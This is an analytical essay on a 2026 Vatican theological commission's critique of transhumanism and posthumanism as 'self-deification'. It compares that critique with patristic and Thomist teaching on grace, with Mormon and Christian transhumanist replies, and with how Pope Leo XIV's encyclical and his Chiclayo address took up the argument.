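The Commission compares the dream of some transhumanists and posthumanists to the serpent's promise in the Garden of Eden, "becoming like gods" (§24). It cites Genesis 3:4, although in most Bibles those words are in verse 5. In verse 4 the serpent promises Eve that she and Adam will not die, and critics hear both promises in transhumanism.

In the Commission's reading, Adam and Eve went wrong by becoming suspicious of God (§140). God had given them everything and then a command, and the serpent persuaded them that the command was not for their good. They tried to seize a likeness to God, whom they no longer trusted. Their wish to resemble him was not itself wrong, since Genesis has already said that God made people in his image.

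At the end of the same chapter, God bars the way to the tree of life so that the couple will not live forever. Irenaeus, a second-century bishop of Lyon, read this as an act of pity, because endless life would have made sin endless too. His reading answers an objection a transhumanist could raise, that God withheld what medicine may one day supply. The Commission does not use this passage, but it would have helped, because it explains why a much longer life might be a misfortune for someone who stayed the same inside.

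The Commission quotes Irenaeus's teaching that Christ "became what we are" so that people might become what he is. It also quotes a passage in which Irenaeus describes human beings as unfinished from the start. They have to grow, become adults, gain strength and receive glory before they can see God, because "only the Uncreated is perfect". This is close to Bostrom's view of human nature as a half-baked beginning, but Irenaeus thought God directs the growth. In the same chapter, Irenaeus scolds people who will not wait for this growth and want to be like God before they have become human. The Commission leaves out that remark, although it would strongly support the document's argument.

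Athanasius wrote that God became human to make people God. The International Theological Commission's *Theology, Christology, Anthropology* (1981) defended this statement against modern theologians who thought it too Greek. They objected that deification encourages people to flee the world and blurs the difference between God and creatures. They preferred to say that God became human so that people could become more human.

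The Commission replied that the two aims coincide. Christ's divinity made his human nature "more itself" rather than dissolving it, and deification does the same for everyone else. It comes especially through the sacraments. People receive it as members of a communion, never as isolated individuals, which distinguishes it from the "individual immortality" that the Commission attributes to transhumanists (§14).

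A speaker in *We Cannot Ensoul Silicon*, a conversation about Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, draws a test from this. He argues that deification "brings us along with it", whereas destroying human nature and putting something else in its place "is not transcendence", because nobody is brought along. The test counts against a successor species, and against uploading if the Commission is right about the soul, but not against taking a drug for one's memory, since the person who takes it plainly remains the same person.

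#### Why only God can deify

For the claim that deification is "possible only to God" (§161), the Commission cites Thomas Aquinas. The article it refers to, *Whether God alone is the cause of grace?*, comes from his *Summa Theologiae*, and its argument is short:

1. A cause must be more powerful than its effect, so nothing can produce an effect beyond its own kind.
2. Grace is a share in God's nature, which exceeds every other nature.
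3. Therefore no creature can cause grace.
4. God alone can deify, just as only fire can set something else on fire.

The comparison with fire is outdated, since friction and lightning also start fires. The first premise is also doubtful as a general rule, because small causes often have very large effects. But the conclusion can be true without that premise. If grace is God's gift of himself, only God can give it, however powerful anyone else becomes.

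Aquinas's answers to objections matter more for the dispute about technology. One objection is that the visible things used in sacraments, such as the water of baptism, are said to cause grace. Aquinas agrees that they do, as instruments acting by the power of the Holy Spirit, much as a pen writes a poem by the poet's skill. Another objection is that angels enlighten people. Aquinas replies that they do so by teaching, without causing grace.

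Aquinas shows that no drug or implant could deify anyone by its own power, but he does not rule out God working through one. Catholics trust baptism as an instrument because they believe Christ promised to act through it, and they know of no such promise about brain implants.

#### Dante's word

The Commission cites Dante, who coined the verb *transumanar*, meaning to go beyond the human, in the first canto of the *Paradiso* (§24). In his 1814 translation of the poem, Henry Cary wrote of a "transhuman change", more than 140 years before Huxley's essay.

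Dante says that words cannot describe the change and that an example must do until grace grants the experience. The Commission quotes these lines but does not identify the example, which is Glaucus, a fisherman in Ovid's *Metamorphoses* who eats a strange herb and becomes a sea god. The herb in Dante's illustration of grace therefore resembles an enhancement drug. Dante uses the story only as a comparison, but it shows how easily the same images can describe both grace and enhancement.

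In §138 the Commission also quotes Dante's Ulysses, who tells his crew that they "were not made to live like brutes". It reads the speech as expressing the human thirst for the whole of reality, but does not mention how the voyage ends. Ulysses sails beyond the limits of the known world, a storm sinks his ship in sight of a great mountain, and he tells the story from Hell. Readers usually identify the mountain with Purgatory, which Dante climbs with guides sent from heaven. Both journeys begin in the same longing, but they differ in the way the Commission says divinization differs from self-deification.

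### Whom the Commission accuses

Several sentences in the document concern people who usurp or imitate God, and they have different targets.

| Paragraph | The Commission's words | Target |
|---|---|---|
| §24 | the dream of "becoming like gods" | "Certain forms" of transhumanism or posthumanism |
| §49 | "The 'living God' can be replaced by a 'virtual God'" | Digital religion, and people who place total trust in technology |
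| §50 | "they no longer manifest the glory of the Creator, but take His place" | Anyone who reduces persons or the cosmos to matter for transformation |
| §50 | "the implementation of technological potential" | Anyone who treats this as the meaning and final purpose of life |
| §161 | "transhumanist self-deification" | Transhumanists, with no exceptions |

The broadest accusation is the one in §50, which could apply as easily to a mining company or a cosmetic surgeon as to Kurzweil. Mares, who reported on the document before the English version appeared, translated the accusation's last words as "replace Him". The official wording is better, because in the Commission's view people cannot remove God and can only behave as if his role were theirs.

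The term "virtual God" comes from the document's discussion of online religion. The Commission is glad that the internet spreads religious knowledge, but it worries about users who treat search engines as spiritual guides and about requests for virtual blessings and exorcisms (§48). It fears that people will make a god to suit themselves, a "God in its own image and likeness", which promises to save humanity through technological performance (§49). It says only that trust in this promise is "not far from the logic" of transhumanism and posthumanism.

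Some of the best examples come from outside transhumanism. In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put a computer-generated Jesus in a confessional for two months as an experiment, and about two thirds of the visitors who gave feedback described a spiritual experience. Way of the Future is closer to what the Commission fears. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded this church in the 2010s to promote a "Godhead" based on artificial intelligence.

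The Vatican's 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova*, which the Commission cites here, connects the charge of worshipping a machine to the separate charge of playing God. It argues that because people made the machine, those who worship it are really worshipping humanity.

### Can anything go beyond Christ?

In §150, the Commission allows for "no 'trans' or 'post' that the newness of Christ has not already integrated". This means that the risen Christ is already human life at its fullest, so any real advance for humanity brings people closer to him and cannot take them beyond him.

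One of the document's notes recommends a book by the French Jesuit Henri de Lubac on the legacy of Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. De Lubac argued that modern thinkers kept Joachim's hope for a new age but detached it from Christ. The Commission suspects that the same spirit, detached from Christ, can inform transhumanist and posthumanist visions.

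The other note, attached to §58, reports Aquinas's view that God was not obliged to create the best possible world and could have made many things better. The union of divine and human nature in Christ is an exception because nothing created can rise higher than that, so on this view the greatest thing that could happen to human nature has already happened.

These are statements of faith, and no future invention could count against them. But Christian transhumanists may ask why a technological "trans" should be excluded if Christ has taken up every genuine one in advance. The Commission would have to answer case by case, by asking whether a particular change leaves people human.

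### Which transhumanists promise divinity?

Few secular transhumanists promise anything that Athanasius would have recognised as deification. Bostrom's "godlike intelligence" is a hypothetical feat of engineering. Harari, whose *Homo Deus* the Commission cites, does write of upgrading humans into gods, but he says he means something like the Greek gods, who had remarkable powers and many faults.

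Kurzweil comes closest to putting technology in God's place. Asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." In *The Singularity Is Near* he argued that evolution moves towards the qualities believers attribute to God, including knowledge, beauty and love, without ever quite reaching them.

The Commission's fourth charge against the two movements (§60) is that they take a "generally negative view of religious experience" and present it as resigned and fatalistic. This fairly describes More, who complains that faith breeds passivity. But Catholic Outlook's review *Almost a Blasphemy* (2026), first published in *Commonweal*, argues that the theologians may have underestimated how religious these ideas are. According to the reviewer, believers in Silicon Valley await superintelligences that "might as well be gods", optimise their daily habits like ascetics, and sometimes fear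 a future AI that would resurrect and punish those who failed to help create it. If he is right, the charge of self-deification fits these people better than the charge in §60 does, though "virtual God" is more exact for the many who expect a machine to become the god.

Even Kurzweil's version of divinization differs from the Commission's. Harari might call a person with vastly greater powers a god, but in the Commission's sense that person would be no closer to divinization than a newborn baby, and could receive it on the same terms.

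The phrase "exact opposite" is too strong, because a person can seek both a longer life and friendship with God, as many Catholic patients do. It fits only those who expect enhanced powers to complete human life in the way that grace is supposed to. The Commission allows for this in §24 by referring to "certain forms" of the two movements, but drops the qualification in §161.

### Why medicine does not take God's place

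Doctors treat bodies as matter to work on, and they save people from death for a time. Christians have sometimes accused doctors of usurping God's place. In 1722 the English clergyman Edmund Massey preached against smallpox inoculation, arguing that God sends disease to test or punish people.

The Commission takes the opposite view and welcomes medicine's gains for public health (§47). It can do so because its objection in §50 is to *reducing* persons to matter, and a surgeon can repair a heart without thinking that the patient is nothing more than tissue.

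The Bible contains both sides of this distinction. Sirach, a book of the Catholic Old Testament, tells readers to honour doctors because God created them, and to pray as well as take medicine. The second book of Chronicles criticises King Asa for seeking help with his diseased feet from physicians but not from God. The treatment may have been the same in both cases, but the passages differ in what the patient trusts.

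That is a good defence of medicine, but it applies equally to enhancement. A woman could take a drug that slows ageing, thank God for it and expect no salvation from it. §50 describes an attitude, which a person could also have when taking an aspirin. The Commission cannot say that the woman has taken the Creator's place unless it identifies something about the act itself, as *Dignitas Personae* did when it applied the phrase to the attempt to create a new type of human being.

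### Readers who do not believe in grace

The Commission contrasts two routes to fulfilment and says that only one works. An unbeliever may find this contrast empty. Someone who thinks that neither route leads to God will judge the technological one by its results, and will consider an extra century of health better than nothing.

Part of the argument can be made without assuming that God exists. Some of the things people want most, such as love and forgiveness, have value only because another person gives them freely. Someone who used a pill to force another person to love them would not get what they wanted. People who expect technology to satisfy every deep wish have therefore misunderstood some of their wishes. But the Commission relies on the claim that someone offers a gift large enough to fulfil a whole human life, and this reasoning does not show that.

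The Commission partly accommodates such readers. It refers to Christ throughout, but it starts from development and common human experience, and it announces a "specifically Christian and theological" point of view for its argument only in §139. In *'Magnifica Humanitas': Pope Leo Makes His Case for Authentic Humanism*, a commentary on Leo's encyclical, De Souza praises the pope for using a similar order. De Souza thinks the case for Christian humanism must now start from a natural humanism, because people who have lost their sense of human grandeur will not see why God would become human. Even so, the full contrast with self-deification can persuade only readers who come to accept grace.

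Agreement with non-believers can also be more limited than it appears. *Good lord, have progressives and Catholics finally found a common enemy?*, an opinion article from the Australian National University, warmly welcomes the encyclical. But it treats God as "the key metaphor" and calls for people "to recognise the Divine within". The Commission would probably see this as the neo-Gnosticism it criticises, because the article finds divinity in the self and not in someone who gives it.

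### The Mormon transhumanist reply

Religious transhumanists reject the choice between grace and technology. The Commission does not mention them, although they are the obvious counterexamples to §60.

Lincoln Cannon, an American philosopher and software engineer, co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006. He wrote his reply to the Vatican two months before the Commission's document came out, in answer to a speech in which Leo XIV had criticised views that "promise immanent immortality", the same phrase that the Commission uses in §14. Cannon (2026), in *Pope Leo Flatters Sister Death*, makes several arguments:

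- Jesus told his disciples to raise the dead, so believers should expect to gain power over death.
- People have prolonged their lives with technology for thousands of years. If that is transhumanism, humanity "has been transhuman since the first tool we used".
- God presumably knows how to defeat death, and God's children, whom the Bible calls joint heirs with Christ, may come to know it as well.
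- The Bible says that faith without works is dead. Technology is an extension of human works, "made possible by the grace of God".

Cannon accepts that science cannot guarantee happiness, and he thinks people need the virtues of Christ to use science well. He does not accept Leo's statement that death is a "constitutive part" of life, or St Francis's description of death as a sister. He prefers the Book of Mormon's phrase, an "awful monster".

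His view of death has considerable Catholic support. St Paul calls death the last enemy, the book of Wisdom says that God did not make it, and the Catholic Church teaches that it entered human history through sin. The Commission itself writes that grace overcomes "limitation, finitude and transience" (§3). It could answer that Christ overcame death by dying, so Christians can face death without calling it good.

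The Commission also replies on the subject of raising the dead. People whom Jesus raised, such as Lazarus, returned to ordinary mortal life, whereas Christians hope for resurrection to a different kind of life, in a transformed body (§§153–154). Cannon quotes Paul's promise that "we will all be changed", but Paul attributes this change to God.

The argument from works is harder to dismiss. Catholics also believe that people must cooperate with grace, as the Commission says (§162). Cannon does not claim that people save themselves, so "self-deification" misdescribes his view. He differs from the Commission over how much human work can achieve.

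That difference comes from a disagreement about God. Joseph Smith, the founder of the Latter-day Saint movement, taught in 1844 that God had once been a man. If God and human beings are the same kind of being at different stages, people can in principle learn what God knows, and Aquinas's second premise fails because God's nature does not exceed every other nature. Catholics believe that God is the uncreated source of everything that exists, which a creature cannot become by learning. So the Commission could accept much of what Cannon says about works and still reject his conclusion.

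### The Christian Transhumanist Association

Cannon also helped found the Christian Transhumanist Association, whose members come from a wider range of churches and need not share the Mormon view of God. In its short statement of belief, the association presents work against illness, hunger and death as part of God's mission to renew creation, and says that technology, together with following Christ, will help people become "more human".

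In *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a 2026 essay on Leo's encyclical, a Christian transhumanist agrees with the pope on many points. He thinks AI development is becoming more reckless, and he shares Leo's concern that people who treat the human condition as an obstacle may come to value some lives less than others. He calls the pope's Christian humanism laudable but doubts that a Renaissance philosophy has the intellectual tools for a digital age. He argues that Christian transhumanists can take what is sound from both Christian humanism and secular transhumanism. He describes their goal as "truly becoming more than human" through humanity's "fulfillment in faith, hope, and love".

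One reader asked whether it would be better to speak of becoming "more fully human", since "more than human" sounds as if God's creation of human beings was not enough. Francis's sentence in §24 suggests that a Christian can use both expressions. The reader's worry is still reasonable, because most people who hear "more than human" from a transhumanist will think of implants before grace.

The essay has a different weakness, which is that its conclusion gives technology no clear role. In Catholic teaching, faith, hope and love are the three virtues that only God can give a person. If they are what makes people more than human, technology has no part in making them so, and the Commission could endorse the conclusion almost word for word. The essay recommends technical wisdom alongside spiritual wisdom but names no device that would help anyone to love. To disagree with the Commission, its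 author would have to say what technology adds. He could borrow from Aquinas and argue that some technologies prepare people for grace, as good teachers do. For instance, a treatment for severe depression might let a patient pray again. The Commission has no reason to deny that, and would only add that the treatment is not itself grace.

### Catholics in the line of Teilhard

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, developed a Catholic account of humanity's future evolution. He believed that the universe develops towards ever greater consciousness and unity, and that it will converge on the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. He was a friend of Julian Huxley, who wrote the introduction to the English edition of his best-known book. In 1962 the Vatican's doctrinal office warned that his works contained serious errors. Later popes have spoken of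 him more favourably, and Francis cites him in a note to a paragraph of *Laudato si'* that the Commission also refers to (§124).

In *Transhumanism and Catholic Social Teaching*, Jenkins (2025) uses Teilhard to argue that theologians can be open to development that involves technology, then critically evaluates transhumanism. An essay in the National Catholic Reporter uses Teilhard to criticize Leo's encyclical. It argues that Leo presupposes a fixed human essence when he asks how people can use technology while remaining human. Teilhard, it says, would ask what human beings are becoming through technology, and how that process can lead to "greater love rather than mere complexity". On this view, technology is the medium in which the next phase of evolution takes place.

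The objection also applies to the Commission, but less directly. The Commission describes human nature as a dynamic principle rather than "something fixed and static", and it calls human beings "agents in the evolution of the universe itself" (§127), provided they respect the universe's laws. It rules out only an evolutionary leap that would leave humanity behind. Teilhard did not think people could manufacture the Omega Point either, since he held that it already exists and draws the world towards itself. De Lubac, whose book the Commission recommends in support of §150, was one of Teilhard's chief defenders.

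The Commission and Teilhard disagree about how the human form may still change. The Commission holds that Christ has already shown what a complete human being is, and that everyone else grows towards that. Teilhard expected humanity as a whole to reach a state it has never been in, and he was willing to consider drastic means, including what he called a "nobly human" form of eugenics. The Commission could cite that phrase as evidence that trust in evolution needs an outside limit.

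His followers can reply that love sets the limit. The Commission could agree, since it also measures human fulfilment by love (§120). But this standard would settle few actual cases, because a better memory is as useful to a vindictive person as to a loving one.

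## May to November 2026: how Pope Leo XIV took up the critique

On 15 May, ten weeks after the International Theological Commission published its document, Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, which is about how to protect human beings as AI spreads. The date was the anniversary of Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on workers, *Rerum novarum*. The Vatican published the new encyclical on 25 May. In its third chapter, on technology and power, Leo turns from the governance of AI to the ideas behind it and discusses transhumanism and posthumanism by name.

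Leo cites the Commission twice in this passage. He quotes a sentence from §3 of its document about living with both human greatness and limitation, without oversimplifying. He also cites §63 when he writes that speculative ideas can change what people imagine and so influence political choices. Neither citation concerns the four charges in §§57–60. When a pope quotes his advisers in an encyclical, the quoted sentence becomes part of his own teaching, but the rest of their text gains no authority. So only two of the Commission's milder points entered papal teaching under its name. Leo took up other points without attributing them to the Commission.

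| Argument in the March document | What Leo does with it in chapter three of the encyclical |
|---|---|
| People long for the infinite and can respond in four ways (§13). | He keeps finitude and omits the four responses. He adds that people often mature through their limits (§§118–122). |
| The movements trust progress uncritically (§§14, 54). | He repeats John Paul II's question whether progress makes life more human (§129). He offers no counterpart to the rule on enhancement in §55. |
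| They resent the body and forget birth (§§57, 60–61, 86–89). | He warns people against seeing themselves as "a project to be optimized" (§112). He omits resentment, neo-Gnosticism and birth. |
| Some people may come to seem superfluous, and humanity may split in two (§§58–59). | He keeps the first worry (§117) and omits the split. |
| Self-deification is the opposite of divinization (§§24, 161). | He contrasts "technological divinization" with grace (§126). |

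Leo is also warmer than the Commission towards people who make technology. He tells AI developers that innovation can be a way to take part in God's act of creation, and that they therefore bear a particular responsibility (§111 of the encyclical). The doctrinal office had written something similar in *Dignitas Personae*.

### Looser definitions

Leo compares the movements to an archipelago, whose separate islands share one sea (§116 of the encyclical). The sea stands for their shared assumptions that technology has the central role and that people should aspire to transcend the limits of the human condition. He describes transhumanism as the use of technology to increase performance and capabilities. He writes that posthumanism "goes further" by challenging the central place of humanity and imagining people mixed with machines and the environment, perhaps until a new evolutionary stage begins.

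Leo's account is fairer than the March document to the variety within each movement, and it drops the Commission's accusations of presumption, arrogance and escapism. But Hayles celebrates finitude, and Braidotti and Wolfe reject the hope of escaping the body, so none of them shares the second assumption. The Commission also misjudged these writers, but it did see that their attitude to humanity differed from that of the transhumanists. Leo treats posthumanism as transhumanism carried further, which fits Moravec better than Hayles.

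Leo's definition of transhumanism leaves out ageing and death, although the Commission had named individual immortality as the movement's goal. The ambition to overcome them is what most distinguishes transhumanists from everyone else who wants to perform better. Without it, the definition covers a worker who takes drugs to concentrate as easily as it covers Kurzweil. The omission also avoids the question of whether a life of a thousand years counts as immortality.

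Leo names no transhumanist or posthumanist author. He locates these ideas in "some centers of technological power" and, in simplified form, in the media and on social networks (§115). That is plausible, since Kurzweil has worked at Google and Musk owns Neuralink. But Leo gives readers nothing comparable to the books in the Commission's notes, which let them check its definitions.

His main moral objection comes in §117, where he writes that the key issue is the vision behind a technology and not its use as such. If people treat the human being as something to perfect or surpass, he argues, they will more easily accept that some lives are less useful, desirable or worthy, and may then justify "necessary sacrifices" by the most vulnerable.

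This is a prediction about the effects of an idea, and the history of eugenics gives it some support. Bostrom insists that human beings are not disposable, so the effect is not inevitable. People can also treat others as worth less without dreaming of perfection, as they did in slavery, where nobody involved was trying to surpass humanity. In his notes on slavery, Leo cites four fifteenth-century papal bulls and admits that political and economic needs sometimes overcame the demands of the Gospel.

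### Limits as a place to mature

The Commission had argued from what people long for. In §§118–121 of the encyclical, Leo argues from what limits do for people:

1. People now tend to see illness, old age and vulnerability mainly as defects to correct.
2. Yet compassion, generosity and the worship of God find their place within such limits.
3. Those who love cannot avoid suffering, so eliminating suffering entirely would extinguish love and desire as well.
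4. A life that had transcended every limit would therefore no longer be human.

The Commission had already written that limits should be "integrated, not denied" (§131) and that a disability can be an opportunity for wisdom (§118). Leo makes this idea central, and an unbeliever can follow most of it. It resembles a well-known defence of God's goodness by the English philosopher John Hick, who argued that people need a world with hardship to develop morally. But Hick was explaining why God allows suffering, while Leo has to explain which suffering people should not try to remove.

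In the second step, Leo says only that humanity "often" flourishes through its limitations. Nurses may learn compassion from patients with malaria, but nobody would preserve the disease for that reason. Leo agrees that it is right to relieve suffering. His argument therefore gives people a reason to value what they have learned from a limit, but not a way to decide which limits to keep.

The third step is more disputable. It is convincing about grief, since someone who felt nothing when a friend died probably did not love the friend, but less convincing about chronic pain or depression, which often make it harder to love anyone.

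Among transhumanists, this step applies most directly to David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed abolishing suffering, chiefly by genetic engineering. He thinks people could keep their preferences and attachments if their moods still rose and fell but even the worst mood was pleasant. For example, they would miss an absent friend by being less happy than usual.

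One case gives Pearce limited support. In 2019 researchers described Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher with a rare mutation who feels almost no pain and very little anxiety. She married and brought up children, which suggests that love needs less suffering than Leo's sentence implies. But one woman's life cannot show that a whole society could live this way, and Leo was writing about eliminating suffering completely, while Cameron still experiences some.

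Leo then lists reasons to think well of humanity as it is, which the Commission had not done (§§122–125). They include the founding of the Red Cross, the abolition of slavery, the 1951 Refugee Convention and the end of apartheid, as well as parents and nurses whom he calls "martyrs of everyday life". He also quotes Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived Auschwitz, who observed that human beings both invented the gas chambers and walked into them upright, praying.

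Bostrom starts from the same mixture of good and evil and concludes that people should reform the nature that produces the evil. Leo's examples count against Bostrom to some extent, because campaigners ended legal slavery without altering anyone's brain, but the examples do not show that alteration would fail. Leo also stresses that moral progress is slow and often suffers setbacks, which a transhumanist could take as a reason to look for help.

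### The same teaching on grace

Leo stays closest to the March document when he writes about grace. He says that people find an authentic "more than human" through God's grace received in Christ (§126 of the encyclical). He quotes the same sentence from Pope Francis that the Commission quotes in §24, and he cites the same article by Thomas Aquinas on why only God can cause grace. Leo writes of "a relationship that liberates" (§128), while the Commission wrote of "a saving relationship". He leaves out the Commission's references to Dante, Athanasius and the serpent in Eden.

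Leo's wording avoids one of the problems with the Commission's. The Commission initially limited its criticism to "certain forms" of the movements (§24), but later wrote of "transhumanist self-deification" without that limit (§161). This is unfair to believers such as Cannon, who regards technology as a product of grace. Leo objects to an outlook that Cannon does not hold, one that promises "a purely technical form of 'salvation'" (§117).

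Leo adds one new argument here, that an error in an algorithm is a flaw to correct, whereas a person's error can be the start of a profound change (§128). This is a loose description of AI, because developers train neural networks by measuring their errors and adjusting the networks in response. But Leo has conversion in mind. A person who has lied to a friend can repent and ask forgiveness, which is different from becoming more accurate.

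### What the encyclical asks of Catholics

In *Lumen gentium* (1964), its constitution on the Church, the Second Vatican Council taught that Catholics owe the pope's teaching a "religious submission" of mind and will, even when he does not speak infallibly. They can judge how much he intends to bind them from the kind of document, how often he repeats the teaching and how he words it. Catholics owed no such submission to the Commission's document, except to the papal and conciliar teaching it quotes.

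The change matters most for the broad claims. Leo teaches that technology cannot save anyone and that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" (§126). A Catholic who hopes for a successor species now disagrees with a pope, not just his advisers. However, Leo's judgement about which ideas circulate in technology companies is a factual claim that Catholics may assess on the evidence. The charges he left out, such as neo-Gnosticism and arrogance, are still the theologians' opinions when applied to transhumanists.

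The encyclical settles very little about particular techniques. Leo says people can embrace progress that relieves suffering and "unlocks new possibilities", provided they do not abandon "the capacity for relationship and love" (§126). New possibilities go beyond medical treatment, so a safe drug that improved a healthy person's memory might well meet this condition. The rulings on embryos and genetic engineering in *Dignitas Personae* still stand, and a Catholic who wants a definite answer about a technique will usually find more there.

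### Fernández on the "mystique" of overcoming limits

Cardinal Fernández, who had authorised the March document as president of the Commission, also spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. *Address by His Eminence Card. Victor Manuel Fernández* discusses only §§118–130, which he called the "most theological" paragraphs. He said that transhumanism contains a "mystique" whose highest ideal is to remove every limit.

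He called this a "false mysticism", the opposite of a life of faith, hope and charity. In his account, total trust in technology replaces faith, hope shrinks to expecting a new product to relieve boredom, and people forget love because they prefer to own things. The Commission had complained that the two movements take a negative view of religion (§60). Fernández went further by treating transhumanism as something like a rival religion.

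The second and third substitutes fit an ordinary shopper better than a transhumanist. The central claim has more support, because More's *Extropian Principles* call for people to endlessly overcome constraints on their progress. Bostrom, however, values enhancement because he thinks it could make lives better, and he would presumably give up an enhancement that made them worse. Someone in the grip of the mystique that Fernández describes would keep it anyway, because their aim was to go beyond the limit.

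Fernández also said that some posthumanists explain people's sense of emptiness by claiming that humanity has reached its "expiry date". He named nobody, and the claim does not fit Braidotti or Wolfe. He expressed gratitude for new medical treatments and said that a limitation is "not always" a flaw to correct.

### The address in Chiclayo

Leo returned to the subject on 13 November 2026, while speaking at the Santo Toribio de Mogrovejo Catholic University in Chiclayo during a journey through Uruguay, Argentina and Peru. He had been the university's grand chancellor while bishop of the city. A month before the speech, surgeons had removed the lower lobe of his right lung to treat cancer.

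In the Vatican's text of *Apostolic Journey to Peru*, Leo XIV (2026) tells the university that "science without a conscience ruins everyone's life". He calls submission to the technocratic paradigm the deadliest risk, because it reduces reality to material data and makes efficiency the supreme value. He encourages professors and students to seek a wisdom that no machine or program can possess.

He then turned to transhumanism and posthumanism. *Pope Leo slams trans, posthumanist ideology, urges followers to embrace life* (Stevenson, 2026) reproduces this part from a segment Leo posted online. Leo described both movements as currents that expect technology to eliminate disease, pain, ageing "and even death itself". His definition in May had left out this ambition. He now attributed it to posthumanists as well, although most of them do not have it.

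Leo called the promises a "mirage" and the idea of people perfected by cybernetics and biotechnology an "illusion". He contrasted them with the Christian view that a limitation is not a "manufacturing defect" but "the very condition of human grandeur". According to InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte en la universidad de Chiclayo* (2026), he said that people who recognise their fragility become open to solidarity and to God, while the myth of self-sufficiency leads to selfishness. ICN's *Peru* adds his warning that this myth could lead people to discard the weak.

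"The very condition" is a stronger claim than the encyclical's "often", because it means that human greatness would be impossible without limits. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum has made a similar point without theology, arguing that Homer's gods cannot be truly brave because they cannot die. Her argument counts against complete immortality but not against a cure for ageing, since a firefighter who never aged could still die in a fire, and would be risking many more years than firefighters risk now.

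Leo also warned against treating scientific progress as "a privilege reserved for millionaires seeking immortality" when whole peoples live in poverty and under oppression. *Pope Leo at Catholic university in Peru* (O'Connell, 2026) reports the remark in almost the same words. InfoVaticana reports it as a claim that the promises of immortality end up as a privilege for millionaires, which changes a demand about whom science should serve into a prediction about who will benefit. The demand is easier to defend, and many transhumanists would accept it.

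The prediction would also fit badly with the word "mirage". If technology will never defeat death, millionaires cannot buy immortality and the poor lose nothing by going without it. The poor could still lose the money and research effort spent on the attempt, as the Commission complained in §63. Leo suggested a better use for both. According to ICN, he said the university should use scientific innovation to bridge social divides, following the example of its patron, a sixteenth-century archbishop of Lima who learned indigenous languages and defended the people who spoke them.

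Sources differ on what Leo said about technology in general. ICN quotes him as calling it "never neutral", which is also the encyclical's wording. In the Vatican's English text, he says that it is "not always neutral" and that its forms "at times" bear the interests of their designers. The softer wording allows for tools that carry no particular outlook, so the case against any given device depends on who designed it and why.

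### Who answered what

Catholic specialists received the International Theological Commission's March document warmly. Amor Pan, who coordinates the observatory of bioethics and science at Spain's Fundación Pablo VI, judged it timely and seriously grounded. M. Carbajo-Núñez, writing on the blog of the Alphonsian Academy, a school of moral theology in Rome, focused more on the first chapter. He connected its account of development with ecology, arguing that neither is possible without an adequate view of the human being.

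The fullest response from a bioethicist, Joseph Meaney's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* (National Catholic Bioethics Center, 23 June 2026), covers both texts. Meaney calls the March document "a massive Catholic critique" of transhumanism and posthumanism. He thinks Leo took up the subject urgently because ideas that were once mainly theoretical could now guide the development of AI. He agrees with the encyclical's warnings but finds that its many images make it feel "fragmented". The passage on transhumanism supports this criticism, since Leo moves within a few pages from an archipelago to Auschwitz and Beethoven's Ninth Symphony.

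In the National Catholic Bioethics Center's summary of the encyclical, Meaney also describes transhumanism as "a form of neo-Gnosticism". That label comes from the Commission. Leo does not use it when he discusses the movements in chapter three, but readers of the summary could easily think he did.

Two Catholic critics questioned particular claims. One, in the review first published in *Commonweal*, responded to §60 of the March document by arguing that Silicon Valley's hopes are themselves religious. The other, in the *National Catholic Reporter* essay inspired by Teilhard, accused Leo of assuming a fixed human essence. Leo can partly answer this, because he defines the essence of humanity as the capacity for relationship and love, which does not tie it to one bodily form. But if enhanced descendants, or even a machine, had that capacity in full, they would seem to have what he calls essential,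 and he would need another reason to say that they must not surpass present humanity.

Transhumanists replied to the pope rather than to his theologians. Cannon answered a speech by Leo before the March document came out. The Christian transhumanist essay on human magnificence and the friendly opinion article from the Australian National University were both about the encyclical.

The Chiclayo address drew attention mainly for its remark about millionaires. *Pope Leo XIV Takes On Silicon Valley's Immortality Dream in Chiclayo* (Hale, 2026) presents it as a challenge to the technology industry, though the passage Leo posted names no company or place.

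None of these opponents addressed the Commission's four charges one by one. Bostrom, More, Hayles and Braidotti are best placed to do so, but their works that bear on the charges all appeared before 2026. How they would answer §§57–60 has to be inferred from those books and essays, and any of these writers might answer differently today.
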